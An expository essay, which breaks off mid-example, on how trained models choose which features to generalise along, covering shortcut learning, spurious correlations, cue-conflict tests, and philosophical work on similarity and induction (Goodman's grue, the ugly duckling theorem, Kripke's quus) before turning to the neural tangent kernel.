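# How learned models choose which features to generalise along beyond their training data

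## What does it mean for a model to generalise along one feature rather than another?

In machine learning, generalisation is what a model does with inputs that were not among its training examples. A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training uses examples to set them. The examples might be photographs labelled with the name of the animal, or stretches of text paired with the word that comes next. More than one function always fits a finite set of examples. These functions agree on the examples but differ on other inputs, so what a trained model does with a new input must depend on something besides the examples.

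Suppose every item in a data set is either a red square labelled A or a blue circle labelled B. A model that goes by colour gets all of them right, and so does a model that goes by shape. So do two rules that combine colour and shape, one giving A only to items that are both red and square, the other giving A to anything that is red or square. These rules disagree about a red circle, which gets A from the colour rule and the "red or square" rule but B from the other two.

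| Label A goes to items that are | Red square (in training) | Blue circle (in training) | Red circle (new) | Blue square (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | A | B | A | B |
| square | A | B | B | A |
| red and square | A | B | B | B |
| red or square | A | B | A | A |

Two colours and two shapes make four possible items. Training covers two of them, leaving four ways to label the other two, all shown in the table. Ten two-valued properties make 1,024 possible items, and a training set covering half of them would leave 2<sup>512</sup> ways to label the rest. In general, Bell and Wang (2024) observe in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly.

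A feature is a property of the input that a model could use to produce its output, such as the colour or shape of an object or the tone of a text. A model generalises along colour if its output follows the colour when other features would lead to a different output. Resemblance alone doesn't determine which label the red circle should get, because it resembles the red square in colour and the blue circle in shape. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that similarity means nothing until someone specifies the respect in which things are compared.

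### Why training leaves the question open

A neural network turns input numbers (such as the brightness of each pixel) into output numbers through layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple nonlinear step between layers. Training usually begins with random parameters. A loss function compares the network's outputs with the correct answers and gives one number for the total error. The training program then calculates, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter grew slightly. Together, these rates are the gradient. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this process many thousands of times.

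The loss is a sum over the training examples, which do not include the red circle. Two networks that give the same outputs on every training example therefore have the same loss, even if their outputs for a red circle differ.

A model with only two parameters makes this concrete. Code red as +1 and blue as −1, square as +1 and round as −1, and let the model compute

score = *w*<sub>c</sub> × colour + *w*<sub>s</sub> × shape,

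with a positive score meaning A. The red square scores *w*<sub>c</sub> + *w*<sub>s</sub> and the blue circle scores the negative of that, so the loss depends only on the sum of the two weights. Weights of (4, 0), which ignore shape, have the same loss as (0, 4), which ignore colour, and as (2, 2). The red circle scores *w*<sub>c</sub> − *w*<sub>s</sub>, which comes to 4, −4 and 0 in the three cases: A, B and a tie.

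Gradient descent does not settle this. The loss depends only on the sum of the two weights, so each step changes both by the same amount and leaves their difference unchanged. The model's score on the red circle depends on that difference, so training never changes it. Suppose colour is coded as ±3 instead of ±1. If both weights start at zero, the colour weight grows three times as fast as the shape weight, and the model classifies the red circle as A. Colour and shape still have the same predictivity, meaning that each agrees with the correct answer equally often in the training data. But colour now has greater availability, meaning that this model can extract and use it more easily.

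Real networks are more complex than a sum of two weights, but their training data also fail to single out one solution. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025), a position paper on how training data shape models, calls this underspecification. Many parameter settings reach equally low loss, and some of them solve the problem in qualitatively different ways, so they generalise differently beyond the training data.

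A model's inductive bias determines which generalisation it learns when the training examples allow several. Gordon and Desjardins start from Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, which covers any basis for choosing one generalisation over another "other than strict consistency with the instances". In the two-weight model, the inductive bias consists of the form of the function, the starting weights, the coding of colour and the use of gradient descent. For full-sized networks, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, list four ingredients: the architecture (how the layers connect), the loss function, the optimisation procedure and the training data. Mitchell's definition excludes the data. This narrower sense is more useful here because it separates what the examples settle from what they leave open.

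Developers first pretrain large language models for a long time on broad text, then fine-tune them briefly on a narrower set, such as instructions paired with good answers. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters instead of random ones. In the two-weight model, training did not change the starting difference. That isn't guaranteed in a large network, but everything that pretraining left in the parameters is still inductive bias relative to the fine-tuning examples.

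### Shortcuts and nested sets of rules

By 2020 researchers had collected many cases of networks succeeding for the wrong reasons, and had described them variously as dataset bias, covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect. Geirhos and colleagues proposed treating these as one phenomenon, and sorted decision rules into nested sets to do so.

Their example uses small images that each show a star or a moon. In training, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The widest set of rules contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "star whenever there is a white pixel" (both shapes contain white pixels). A smaller set within it contains the rules that fit the training images. Some of these overfit, meaning they classify the training images correctly but fail on new images from the same source.

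The next set holds the rules that also pass an ordinary test, in which the experimenter splits one pool of data at random, trains the model on one part and tests it on the other. Rules based on shape, location and the number of white pixels all pass. Counting pixels works because the moons are smaller than the stars. More testing of this kind will never separate these rules, just as more red squares and blue circles would never separate colour from shape. The innermost set contains what Geirhos and colleagues call the intended solution, which still works under a distribution shift, when new cases differ systematically from the training data. The pixel-counting rule fails when the objects vary in size, and the location rule fails when they are moved.

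A shortcut is a rule that works on the ordinary test but fails when conditions change. The simple network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on the stars and moons learned one. It did well on the ordinary test but fell to random guessing once location no longer predicted category. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, could not have learned this shortcut from the same data, because its design rules it out. The first network did generalise consistently to stars it had not seen, but they describe such cases as a failure to generalise "in the intended direction".

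Outside toy examples, changing the conditions may also change the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) describes a setting that avoids this problem. Its model predicts how likely one search algorithm is to beat another on a numerical problem. Both algorithms use only which of two candidate solutions is better, not by how much, so stretching the scale of the values while keeping their order doesn't affect how likely each algorithm is to win. It does change the model's inputs. The model's R² (roughly, the share of the variation in outcomes that its predictions account for) was 0.85 on ordinary test problems and 0.23 on the stretched ones, whereas a model restricted to inputs that stretching doesn't change scored 0.45 on both. Some of the 0.85 therefore came from a shortcut that the ordinary test did not reveal.

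### Spurious for whom?

A core feature predicts the correct answer both in training and in the new cases. A spurious feature predicts it in training but not, or not reliably, in the new cases. The training data alone is not enough to tell which is which. Suppose the red squares and blue circles are blocks that somebody sorted for a board with square and round holes. Then shape is core and colour is spurious. If the same person had sorted them for a display of paints, colour would be core and shape spurious, even though the training examples would be the same.

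Statisticians define a spurious correlation as one that is not causal, which avoids the appeal to purpose. Machine learning researchers seldom use this definition. Of the 287 papers on the subject that Bell and Wang classified, 12 invoked causation, while 126 objected to a correlation because it would not generalise, 104 because it was irrelevant to the task, 80 because relying on it could do harm and 53 because a human would not use it. Some papers fall into more than one group. These standards can conflict. Tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so the correlation between them is not causal, but a model that predicted tidal range from moonlight might do quite well.

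The definition of spurious above agrees with the 126, but it still needs someone to name the new cases. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation holds under every conceivable distribution, so if we demanded generalisation without limits, every correlation would be spurious. They conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data itself and usually reflects what a developer or user expects. This seems right, though once someone has named the task and the new cases, whether a feature's correlation holds in them is a matter of fact.

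Tanaka and colleagues formally define a spurious feature by splitting the input into two parts. One part is spurious if it carries information about the answer that the core part lacks in training, but carries none in deployment. Taken strictly, this definition excludes the red squares, because shape already determines the label in training and colour adds no information, though a model may still rely entirely on colour. The definition fits data in which the core feature predicts the label imperfectly, where a shortcut can do better on the training examples than the intended rule. When two features agree perfectly, the looser definition is the one that applies.

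### The conflict test

When two features agree throughout training, an experimenter needs inputs on which they point to different answers to find out which one the model uses. The experimenter first checks on ordinary held-out examples that the model has learned the task, then builds these inputs, keeping everything else the same, and counts how often the output follows each feature. For the coloured shapes, this means showing both red circles and blue squares. Red circles alone would not distinguish a model that uses "square" from one that uses "red and square", because both rules give B for them. The experimenter also trains several models from different random starts, since a single model's result may be due to chance.

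Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, ran almost this experiment, with colours, shapes and the invented labels "dax" and "fep". Because it measures which feature a learner prefers but not how many features it uses, they added two more training sets. In the red-square example, with colour as the true rule, one set would contain only squares, with red ones labelled A and blue ones labelled B. The other would contain the same squares plus blue circles labelled B. In each case, the learner must then classify a red circle.

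A learner that looks for the simplest sufficient rule answers A, because the blue circles confirm that shape doesn't matter. A learner that goes by overall resemblance to stored examples becomes less certain, because the test item now resembles both a circle labelled B and the red square labelled A. The drop in accuracy from one training set to the other measures how much the learner spreads its decision over several features. In a simulation where neither feature was easier to learn, a linear model showed no drop, a Gaussian process (a method that predicts from closeness to the training examples) showed a large one, and a small neural network fell in between. All three had scored at chance on the conflict test.

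An even split can also occur when a model uses different features for different kinds of input, such as colour for bright images and shape for dim ones. Breaking the results down by brightness would reveal this, but only if the evaluators think to do so.

That proviso is the hardest limitation to get around. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that appeared to distinguish subtle colours in a maze. Rats have crude colour vision at best, and these were smelling the paint. The same paper cites a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on but did surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped because pneumonia rates differ between hospitals. A conflict test between two features on the experimenter's list would have revealed neither the smell nor the hospital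 cue. The coloured blocks have the same problem. A square covers about 27 per cent more area than a circle of the same width, so a model that seems to go by shape may be going by area.

It is hard to build a clean conflict between features in photographs. The standard benchmark uses software to lay the texture of one object over the shape of another. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, show a keyboard with elephant texture that is no longer recognisable as a keyboard, so a model's answer of "elephant" is weak evidence that it favours texture over shape. They also object to the usual score, which is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either shape or texture. A model that gets the shape right 8 per cent of the time and the texture 2 per cent scores the same as one that gets them right 80 and 20 per cent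 of the time.

The shape score also depends on which labels the networks can choose from. Across the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested, the top choice among all labels matched the shape in 4 per cent of the benchmark's images, the texture in 21 per cent, and neither in most of them. When only preselected labels were allowed, the choice matched the shape in 20 per cent and the texture in 30 per cent. On those averages, the shape score, which is the proportion of shape matches among all shape and texture matches, rises from 16 to 40 per cent for the same networks.

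Even with clean images and fair scoring, the result shows only what a model does when features disagree, which they mostly do not in ordinary images. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that a model can follow one feature in a conflict because it is more conspicuous, yet depend on another to classify ordinary images correctly. They instead suppress one feature at a time, by blurring away texture or shuffling patches to break up shape, and measure how much accuracy falls. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, agree with this distinction and add that the losing feature may still be present in the network's internal layers. But they point out that the fall in accuracy depends both on how much the model relied on the feature and on how much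 useful information the suppression destroyed, and there is no obvious way to tell when a blur and a shuffle are equally strong.

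## Can similarity, or a principle about similarity, say how examples should be extended?

The easiest answer to the question of the red circle is to give it the label of whatever it most resembles, the kind of answer Goodman (1972) criticised in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. He wrote that the future is bound to be like the past in some way or other. Suppose a scientist measures a material's electrical conductivity at several temperatures, and the results fall on a straight line. A next result on the line would be like the earlier ones because it lies on the same line. Any next result off the line would also be like them, because some curve passes through it and all the earlier results. "Expect more of the same" therefore predicts nothing until someone specifies in which respect.

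Which features matter when judging similarity depends on who is comparing and why. Goodman's example is the luggage at an airport check-in. A bystander may notice the colour and shape of the bags, while the pilot cares about weight and the passengers about destination and owner. A bystander may therefore find a black suitcase bound for Oslo more like a black suitcase bound for Lima, while a passenger may find it more like a green rucksack bound for Oslo. Limiting the comparison to a single quality, such as pitch, doesn't always settle which things are most alike. The note next to middle C is closest to it in frequency, but a musician may hear the C an octave above as more like it.

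Saying in what respect two things are similar removes the ambiguity, but Goodman thought it also removes the need to talk about similarity. He compared similarity with motion, where "The train is moving" is incomplete until someone adds "relative to the platform", and the completed sentence is still about motion. "These bags are alike" is also incomplete, but once someone adds "in weighing twenty kilos", the sentence means only that both bags weigh twenty kilos.

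### Counting shared properties

One way to avoid choosing the respect in which things are similar would be to count every property that two things share, and to call the pair with the most shared properties the most similar. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that, counted this way, any two different things share the same number of properties, a result he named the ugly duckling theorem. The red square and blue circle from the training examples, together with the new red circle, are enough to show this.

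Two predicates count as the same if they are true of the same objects. Each predicate is either true or false of each of the three objects, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 predicates.

| Predicate | Red square | Blue circle | Red circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| red or blue | true | true | true |
| red | true | false | true |
| round | false | true | true |
| square or blue | true | true | false |
| square | true | false | false |
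| blue | false | true | false |
| red and round | false | false | true |
| red and blue all over | false | false | false |

For any two of the objects, a predicate true of both may be either true or false of the third, so exactly two predicates are true of both. By the same reasoning, exactly two are false of both, so any two objects share two predicates and agree on four. The red circle shares "red" and "red or blue" with the red square, and "round" and "red or blue" with the blue circle. Even the red square and the blue circle share two. With *n* objects, every pair shares 2<sup>*n*−2</sup> predicates and agrees on 2<sup>*n*−1</sup>, so by this count an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

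Most people's first reaction is that "square or blue" isn't a real property and shouldn't count. But which predicates look artificial depends on which ones we start with. Call an item *matched* if it is a red square or a blue circle, and *mismatched* if it is a red circle or a blue square. Colour and matching together describe all four items completely, just as colour and shape do. Someone who started with colour and matching would have to define "square" as "red and matched, or blue and mismatched", which looks just as artificial. The choice affects the answer:

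| Basic predicates | Red circle shares with red square | Red circle shares with blue circle |
|---|---|---|
| colour and shape | red | round |
| colour and matching | red | nothing |
| shape and matching | nothing | round |

Resemblance leaves the red circle tied on the first list, but gives it the label A on the second and B on the third.

In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson examines several ways of escaping the theorem's conclusion. Philosophers have often stated the problem by saying that any two things share infinitely many properties. But the proof above uses only eight predicates, so a more careful treatment of infinity can't be the whole solution.

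A more popular response is that only some predicates correspond to properties. Philosophers call this a sparse conception of properties, while on an abundant conception every predicate corresponds to one. Blumson shows that several sparse conceptions don't help. If we keep only the predicates that something satisfies, we lose "red and blue all over", but no pair shared it, so the number of properties each pair shares doesn't change. If we keep only the most specific predicates (here, those true of a single object), no two objects share any properties, so all pairs are again equally similar.

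The philosopher David Armstrong proposed something in between. He allowed a property of being both red and square if something has both properties, but no negative or disjunctive ("either ... or ...") properties. Blumson, following John Bacon, shows that each object would then have only one property, and objects that differ would share none. Suppose red and square are properties and some block has both. Then red-and-square is a property too. But "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or both red and square", a disjunction of two properties. Since Armstrong allows no disjunctions of different properties, red and red-and-square must be the same property. By the same reasoning, square is the same property as red-and-square, and so the same property as red. The same holds for any two properties of one object.

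Blumson prefers to keep all the predicates and weight them. Each predicate gets a peculiarity *p* between 0 and 1, and a weight of 1 − *p*. He requires that for any two incompatible predicates,

*p*(*a* or *b*) ≥ *p*(*a*) + *p*(*b*),

from which it follows that "red or blue" never weighs more than "red". An equals sign would be too strict. If red and yellow were equally peculiar, and so were orange and purple, then "red or orange" would have to be exactly as peculiar as "yellow or purple", even though red things look like orange ones and yellow things don't look like purple ones. With weights, some pairs can be more alike than others. But the inequality is compatible with giving colour more weight than shape and with the reverse. Goodman had considered weighting too, and objected that importance changes with every shift of context and interest.

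### Weighted features and the work they leave undone

Psychologists had reasons of their own to want a measure with weights. Many had treated similarity as closeness in a space where each object is a point. Amos Tversky found in 1977 that people's judgments don't behave like distances. They rate North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea, whereas the distance between two points is the same in both directions. His contrast model replaces the points with sets of features:

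*s*(*a*, *b*) = θ *f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − α *f*(*A* ∖ *B*) − β *f*(*B* ∖ *A*)

Here *A* and *B* are the sets of features of *a* and *b*, *A* ∩ *B* contains the features they share, and *A* ∖ *B* contains those that only *a* has. The function *f* measures how salient a set of features is. The nonnegative constants θ, α and β weight the shared features, the features only *a* has and the features only *b* has, respectively.

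Suppose all three constants are 1, colour has salience 2, shape has salience 1, and saliences add up. The red circle's similarity to the red square is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, and its similarity to the blue circle is 1 − 2 − 2 = −3, so it is more like the red square. If we swap the two saliences, it is more like the blue circle. The asymmetry appears when α and β differ. *Two Conceptions of Similarity* (Blumson, 2018) compares a pea that is green, round and yucky with a chickpea that is brown, round and tasteless. If dissimilarity is the number of properties the first thing has and the second lacks, the pea differs from the chickpea by two (green and yucky) and the chickpea differs from the pea by one (brown).

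Tversky's model takes the features and their salience as given. He described the features in use as "a product of a prior process of extraction and compilation". Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that this prior process explains why a category holds together. The weight of a feature varies with the task and with what else is on view, so similarity can't hold a category together unless something else has chosen the features. They called similarity "at least as much a consequence as a cause of conceptual coherence". Goodman's example of printed letters illustrates this. A lower-case *a* looks more like a *d* than like a capital *A*, yet readers put *a* and *A* together, and Goodman could find nothing that all the *a*'s have in common except that they are *a*'s.

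Knowing which pairs of things people judge similar is not always enough to work out the respects in which they are similar. Goodman's objection uses three discs: one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two of them share a colour, but no colour belongs to all three. Logicians have since found conditions under which a set of properties can be recovered from pairwise likeness, but they are demanding. One is that no property is a special case of another, so the set cannot include both red and scarlet.

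Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, in *Respects for Similarity*, accept most of the case against similarity but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that similarity is flexible but not arbitrary, because the act of comparing two things determines the respects in which they count as similar, and does so in regular ways that psychologists can study. Asked how a cloud is like a sponge, five-year-olds typically answer that both are round and fluffy, while adults answer that both hold water and give it back. People judge a snake and a raccoon to be more alike when someone has mentioned pets. A young child who is shown an object and asked for "another one" is less likely to choose by shape than one who is told the object is a "wug" and asked for another wug.

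This answers the charge that psychologists explain nothing when they appeal to similarity, but it doesn't settle the case of the red circle. Comparing the red circle with the red square presumably makes colour stand out, and comparing it with the blue circle makes shape stand out. Something else would have to determine which feature matters.

Other defenders of similarity point out that a measure can depend on context and still be exact. Peter Gärdenfors replaces the single space of the older theory with many, such as one for colour and one for pitch, and context decides which of them matter. He treats a natural property as a region of such a space that includes everything lying between any two of its members. The models in *Concept Formation* (1994) produce such regions by assigning each point to the nearest of several central examples. The positions of the examples and the distances between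 points then determine the categories, so similarity helps to constitute properties, the role Goodman denied it. Similarity also isn't redundant in the way he described, because a weighted comparison across several spaces may not reduce to any one shared property. Goodman's claim that similarity is too slippery for serious use therefore looks too strong. His claim that someone or something must supply the respects in which things are compared still holds, because Gärdenfors's account takes the spaces and the distances within them as given.

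Nina Poth, a philosopher of cognitive science, gives feature matching a probabilistic basis. In such models, a learner who has seen one labelled example considers several hypotheses about which things share its label. The chance that a new item has the label is the total probability of the hypotheses that include it. If, after seeing the red square labelled A, the learner assigns a probability of 60 per cent to "red things", 30 per cent to "square things" and 10 per cent to "everything", the red circle has a 70 per cent chance of being an A and a blue square has a 40 per cent chance. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths showed in 2001 that this calculation has the same form as one of Tversky's measures, with hypotheses replacing features and probabilities replacing salience. This gives the salience weights a clear meaning, but the learner needs probabilities for the hypotheses before seeing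 any examples. Swapping the figures for "red things" and "square things" would lower the red circle's chance to 40 per cent.

### Grue

Something must therefore specify the respects in which things count as similar. A general principle might do this, but Goodman had shown in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that the obvious one leads to contradictory predictions. That principle is that if all the observed things of some kind have had a property, we should expect the next one to have it too.

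Choose a future time *t*, say the start of the year 2050. A thing is *grue* if either

- someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or
- nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue.

Every emerald examined so far has been green. Each has also been grue, because it was examined before 2050. Under the principle, we should therefore expect all emeralds to be green and, equally, all emeralds to be grue. These predictions differ for an emerald first dug up in 2051, which would have to be blue to be grue. An object doesn't need to change colour to be grue. A sapphire that is always blue and stays underground until 2051 is grue today.

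Goodman called predicates like "green" *projectible*, meaning that observed cases support extending them to unobserved ones. Everyone agrees that "grue" is not projectible, and the problem is to find the difference. The date in the definition of "grue" is not enough alone to distinguish it from "green". Suppose we define *bleen* as "examined before *t* and blue, or not examined before *t* and green". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could then define "green" as "examined before *t* and grue, or not examined before *t* and bleen". For this speaker, the definition of "green" mentions a date, and the definitions themselves give no reason to prefer either vocabulary.

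The philosopher Frank Jackson argued in 1975 that the evidence for green differs from the evidence for grue. The emeralds in our sample are grue only because someone examined them before *t*. If nobody had, they would still have been green, and so not grue. A sample is a bad guide when it has the property only because of how somebody collected it. This seems to describe how we actually reason, but it assumes that the emeralds would still have been green if nobody had examined them. A grue speaker could insist that they would still have been grue, and therefore blue. To reject that, we have to extend greenness from examined emeralds to unexamined ones, which is the step that needed support.

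### Four ways to choose the respects

Goodman's answer was *entrenchment*. A predicate is well entrenched if people have often used it, or another predicate true of the same things, in predictions about new cases. When two hypotheses fit the evidence but conflict about new cases, we should drop the one with the less entrenched predicate. This rule favours "green", which has a long record of such use, over "grue", which has none. New terms can still enter science because they inherit some entrenchment from the broader classes they fall under. For example, the name of a newly made compound inherits some from the long record of predictions about chemical compounds.

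Entrenchment depends on the history of a word, which has no influence on the colour of emeralds. If our ancestors had talked of grue, the rule would now favour grue. Goodman did not see this as an objection, because he thought that justifying induction meant describing the practice well, adjusting the rules to fit the inferences we accept and the inferences to fit the rules. *Seven Strictures on Similarity* has the same idea, that inductive practice may provide our standards of similarity and not the other way round. Entrenchment plausibly describes how people choose, but it gives no reason to expect that their choices will succeed. It also doesn't decide between two predicates that both have long records, such as "red" and "square", so the red circle would still have no label.

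In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) looked to biology to explain projectibility. He first connected grue with a puzzle of Carl Hempel's. A black raven supports the claim that all ravens are black. That claim is equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green leaf, being neither black nor a raven, ought to support it too. Quine replied that "non-black" and "non-raven" are no more projectible than "grue". He held that projectible predicates pick out things of a kind, and that we recognise kinds because we are born finding some things more alike than others.

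Quine's argument for an innate standard of similarity is that learning from examples already requires one. A child who learns the word "yellow" from a few yellow things must treat some new things as closer to them than others. Training can change which things the child treats as close, but the first lesson already depends on such a standard, so not all of it can come from training. In Quine's example, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. The pink ellipse is closer in both colour and shape, so the two do not conflict. An innate standard would settle a conflict between them only if it also fixed how much a difference in colour counts against a difference in shape.

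Quine used natural selection to explain why an inborn sense of similarity should fit the world. Creatures that persistently generalise in the wrong way tend to die before they have offspring. He thought that our sense of similarity changes as we grow up, and that science then replaces much of it with standards based on theory, as when zoologists stopped grouping whales with fish. In a mature science such as chemistry, he thought, the general notion of similarity is no longer needed, because chemists can compare substances by their composition.

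This defence of induction is circular, because scientists support the theory of evolution by induction. Quine accepted that, since he saw no standpoint outside science from which to justify science. Grue raises a more specific difficulty. Before *t*, a creature that expected green emeralds and one that expected grue emeralds would have made the same predictions, which would have helped them survive equally well. Selection has acted only on past results, so it cannot have favoured either creature for predicting more accurately. A brain that tracked dates as well as colours would probably be harder to build, and selection could have favoured expecting green for that reason. But being easier to build does not guarantee that a brain's predictions will be right after *t*.

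David Lewis thought that the world itself determines which respects of similarity matter. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) he accepted that there are abundant properties, one for every class of things, however miscellaneous, but held that only a small minority are *natural* and that sharing these makes things resemble each other. Naturalness comes in degrees. The perfectly natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and a property is less natural the more complicated its definition in terms of them. "Grue" has a longer definition than "green", so green is more natural. This ranking doesn't depend on anybody's habits, so a community that spoke of grue would be using a less natural predicate whether or not it knew this.

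Blumson objects that ordinary objects usually resemble each other in respects other than mass and charge. Lewis can reply that naturalness comes in degrees, but greenness itself has a very complicated physical definition, since things reflect green light for many unrelated reasons. A second problem is that the most natural property may not be the useful one. The destination on a luggage label is hardly a physical property, yet it predicts where a bag will turn up much better than the bag's mass does. Even if some properties are objectively natural, people have to find out which ones, and they do this with theories they reached by induction, using the predicates they already had.

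Philosophers disagree about whether the world comes divided in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the world rather than human interests and actions. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, sides with Goodman's view that there are only *relevant* kinds, meaning kinds relevant to some purpose. Lewis's view explains how a whole community could be projecting the wrong predicates, while Goodman's better fits the luggage example.

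The remaining candidate is the principle of choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are grue", but only in a language with a word for green. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", the hypothesis about green is longer. Simplicity also depends on which quantities are measured. At a fixed temperature, the pressure of an ideal gas plotted against its volume gives a curve, but plotted against its density gives a straight line. A scientist who prefers straight lines will find the law simpler if she records density.

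There is a mathematical definition of simplicity that reduces this dependence. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The length depends on the programming language, but only up to a limit. For any two general-purpose languages *U* and *V* there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

|*K*<sub>*U*</sub>(*x*) − *K*<sub>*V*</sub>(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

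This is because one can always put a translator from *V* to *U* in front of a program written for *V*, which adds a fixed length. So if one description is shorter than another by much more than *c* in one language, it is also shorter in the other. But *c* can be large, and the definitions of green and grue differ by only a few words. It is easy to design a language in which grue has the shorter program. Simplicity can therefore rule out wildly complicated hypotheses in any reasonable language, but someone must pick the language before it can decide between hypotheses of similar length. Lewis would pick one whose basic words name natural properties and Goodman one whose basic words are entrenched, which takes us back to their proposals. Even if the language is English, "A goes to red things" and "A goes to square things" are equally short, so simplicity can't decide between them.

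### Why a further rule may not help

Even if philosophers agreed on a principle, such as "always project the more natural property", someone would still have to apply it to cases that nobody had considered when it was adopted. Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work an argument that no stated rule can by itself determine how it applies to such cases.

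Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, *quus*:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If so, the answer that fits what she meant is 5. All her earlier answers agree with both functions. The sceptic asks only what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus, and doesn't doubt her arithmetic. The puzzle about grue concerned what to expect of emeralds, while this one concerns what makes it true that a person was following one rule and not another.

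She might reply that she never worked from examples alone, because she had learned to count out two heaps of stones, push them together and count the result. But she has also used the word "count" only a finite number of times. Perhaps by "count" she meant *quount*. To quount a heap is to count it, unless it was made by joining two heaps and one of them had 57 or more stones, in which case the result is 5. She can explain "count" with a further rule, but the same question arises about the words in that rule. It also arises for the principle "project the more natural property", since "natural" has been used only finitely many times too.

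Another reply is that she was always disposed to answer 125 if asked. Kripke objected that her dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies, and that she is also disposed to make mistakes. If meaning plus were just a matter of what she would answer, her habitual slips would be correct answers to a slightly different function, and she could never get a sum wrong. Kripke also rejected an appeal to simplicity, because simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about what she meant only if there is already a fact about what she meant.

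Kripke took Wittgenstein to accept that there is no such fact about the individual. On this reading, we say that someone means plus when her answers agree with ours often enough for us to treat her as a member of the community of adders. Many philosophers think that Kripke misread Wittgenstein, and that the sceptic goes wrong earlier in the argument by assuming that to grasp a rule is to interpret it, that is, to replace it with other words or another mental picture. If that were so, each interpretation would need another. But in the same section of the *Philosophical Investigations* where he states the paradox, Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that shows in how people follow or break the rule in actual cases.

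John McDowell developed this reply in 1984. Someone who knows how to follow a signpost doesn't usually consult a theory of what arrows mean. She grew up among people who use signposts, and she goes where the arrow points. Likewise, the woman doing the sum was trained by teachers who corrected her, and she carries on to 125 without first choosing between plus and quus. The sceptic may object that this only describes what people do, and that a parrot can also be trained to carry on. McDowell answers that the woman's training brings her into an established practice in which 125 is right and 5 is a mistake, and that we shouldn't expect to explain the difference between right and wrong answers without referring to such a practice. If he is correct, the regress is stopped by the way people already extend examples, which no list of examples or rules could have specified in full.

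## Do neural networks generalise by similarity, and by what measure of it?

A trained network also generalises from its examples without consulting a stated rule, but in its case we can calculate how. Gradient descent changes the parameters in a known way, so a few lines of algebra give the effect of each change on the network's output for an input outside the training set.

### How a training step reaches a new input

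Write *f*(*x*) for the network's output on an input *x*. Write ∇*f*(*x*) for a list that gives, for each parameter, how fast that output would rise if the parameter grew slightly. Each training example has an input *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, a correct answer *y*<sub>*i*</sub> and a shortfall *r*<sub>*i*</sub> = *y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *f*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>). If the loss is half the squared shortfall, added up over the examples, one step of gradient descent changes the parameters by

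Δ*w* = η Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *r*<sub>*i*</sub> ∇*f*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where η is the step size. Each example contributes its own gradient, scaled by how far the network still is from the right answer.

To find what this does to the output on any input *x*, multiply each parameter's change by its effect on that output and add up the results. For a small step, this gives

Δ*f*(*x*) ≈ η Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *r*<sub>*i*</sub> *K*(*x*, *x*<sub>*i*</sub>), with *K*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*′).

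The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing. *K* is a kernel, a function that gives each pair of inputs a number for how strongly learning about one changes the output on the other. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gave this kernel its name. A different loss would replace *r*<sub>*i*</sub> with another measure of error but leave *K* unchanged. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) shows that the error in the approximation shrinks with the square of the step size and is zero for a linear model.

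The effect of each training step spreads between inputs according to their similarity, as measured by *K*. Two inputs are similar when the parameter changes that raise the output on one also raise it on the other. If *K* is zero, training on one input leaves the output on the other unchanged, and if *K* is negative, the two outputs move in opposite directions. Goodman said that someone or something must specify the respects in which things are similar. Here the architecture and the current parameters do so by determining *K*. Two pictures that look alike to a person may not have a high *K*.

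### Colour against shape, worked through

The red squares and blue circles make this concrete. Suppose colour is +2 for red and −2 for blue, while shape is +1 for square and −1 for round. The red square is then the point (2, 1), with the correct answer +1 (label A), and the blue circle is (−2, −1), with −1 (label B). The model is the two-weight sum from before, *w*<sub>c</sub> × colour + *w*<sub>s</sub> × shape. Its gradient with respect to the weights is just the input, so

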